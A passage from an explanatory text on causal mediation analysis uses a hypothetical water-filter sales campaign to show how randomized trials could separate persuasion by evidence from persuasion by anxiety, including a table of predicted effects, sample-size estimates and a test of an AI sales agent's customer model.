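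The estimated effect through anxiety is 47 − 15 = 32 points if the company keeps everyone calm, but 47 − 25 = 22 points if it makes everyone anxious. The estimates differ because the message works better on anxious people, so neither is reliable. The company would have to accept a range or make a further assumption. Even if the estimates agreed, the condition could still fail for some individuals, because differences between people could cancel out.

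When researchers can nudge the mediator but not control it, Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto recommend assigning the nudge at random and measuring how far the mediator moves. This again requires a good measure of anxiety. They also consider designs that test each person twice, but these rarely suit studies of persuasion.

### A trial for inference and affect

For the first filter trial, the company would need one procedure that acts on belief and another that acts on anxiety. To change belief, it could tell some participants, after they read the message, that the laboratory had withdrawn its result because of a faulty instrument. To change anxiety, it could give some participants a calming exercise unrelated to water. The company would randomly assign each person one message and either procedure, both, or neither. Because the withdrawal would be fictional, the company would need participants to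 agree beforehand to a study in which some information might be false, and would have to tell them the truth afterward.

If both procedures worked perfectly, the accounts of the 30-point effect would predict these percentage-point increases in purchases from the new message.

| What made people buy | Neither procedure | Calming only | Withdrawal only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting the evidence | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
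| Anxiety that did not come from the evidence | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Anxiety that came from the evidence | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence and separate anxiety, both necessary | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence or separate anxiety, either sufficient | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The third and fourth accounts predict identical purchases, so the company would have to measure anxiety after the evidence is withdrawn to tell them apart. Anxiety that came from the evidence should then subside, while anxiety that came from the picture of the worried parent should persist.

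Each procedure needs its own checks. The company should ask calmed participants how likely their water is to contain lead, in case the exercise also makes the danger seem smaller. It could also offer everyone an unrelated product, such as a kettle. If calmed participants buy fewer kettles too, the exercise reduces the urge to buy in general, and a drop in filter sales would be weak evidence that fear of lead drives those sales. The withdrawal could make people angry with the company, so another group should receive an equally embarrassing correction about something irrelevant, such as the price of last year's filter.

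The procedures will not work perfectly either. If the exercise calms only half of the anxious customers, an effect that runs entirely through anxiety will fall from 30 points to 15. The company would see the same fall if the exercise worked on everyone but only half of the effect ran through anxiety. To tell these cases apart, the company would have to measure how much anxiety the exercise removed, using a proxy that the exercise itself does not distort. For example, people who have just completed a relaxation exercise may say they feel calm because they think they should.

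Such a trial would also have to be large. Detecting that calming people halves a message's effect takes about 16 times as many participants as detecting the effect itself, because the difference is half as big and the company must estimate it from four groups instead of two. If the original trial needed 200 participants, this one would need about 3,200. That would be expensive with human persuaders, but the petition and manipulation studies each had AI models talk to several thousand people.

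The company could also use the results to test an AI agent's model of its customers. An agent that has learned from ordinary sales will predict the first column correctly whether it has learned model 1 or model 2. The company could keep the other three columns out of the agent's training data and ask the agent to predict them. If the agent predicts that calm customers will keep buying, but they stop, it has mistaken the effect of fear for persuasion by evidence.
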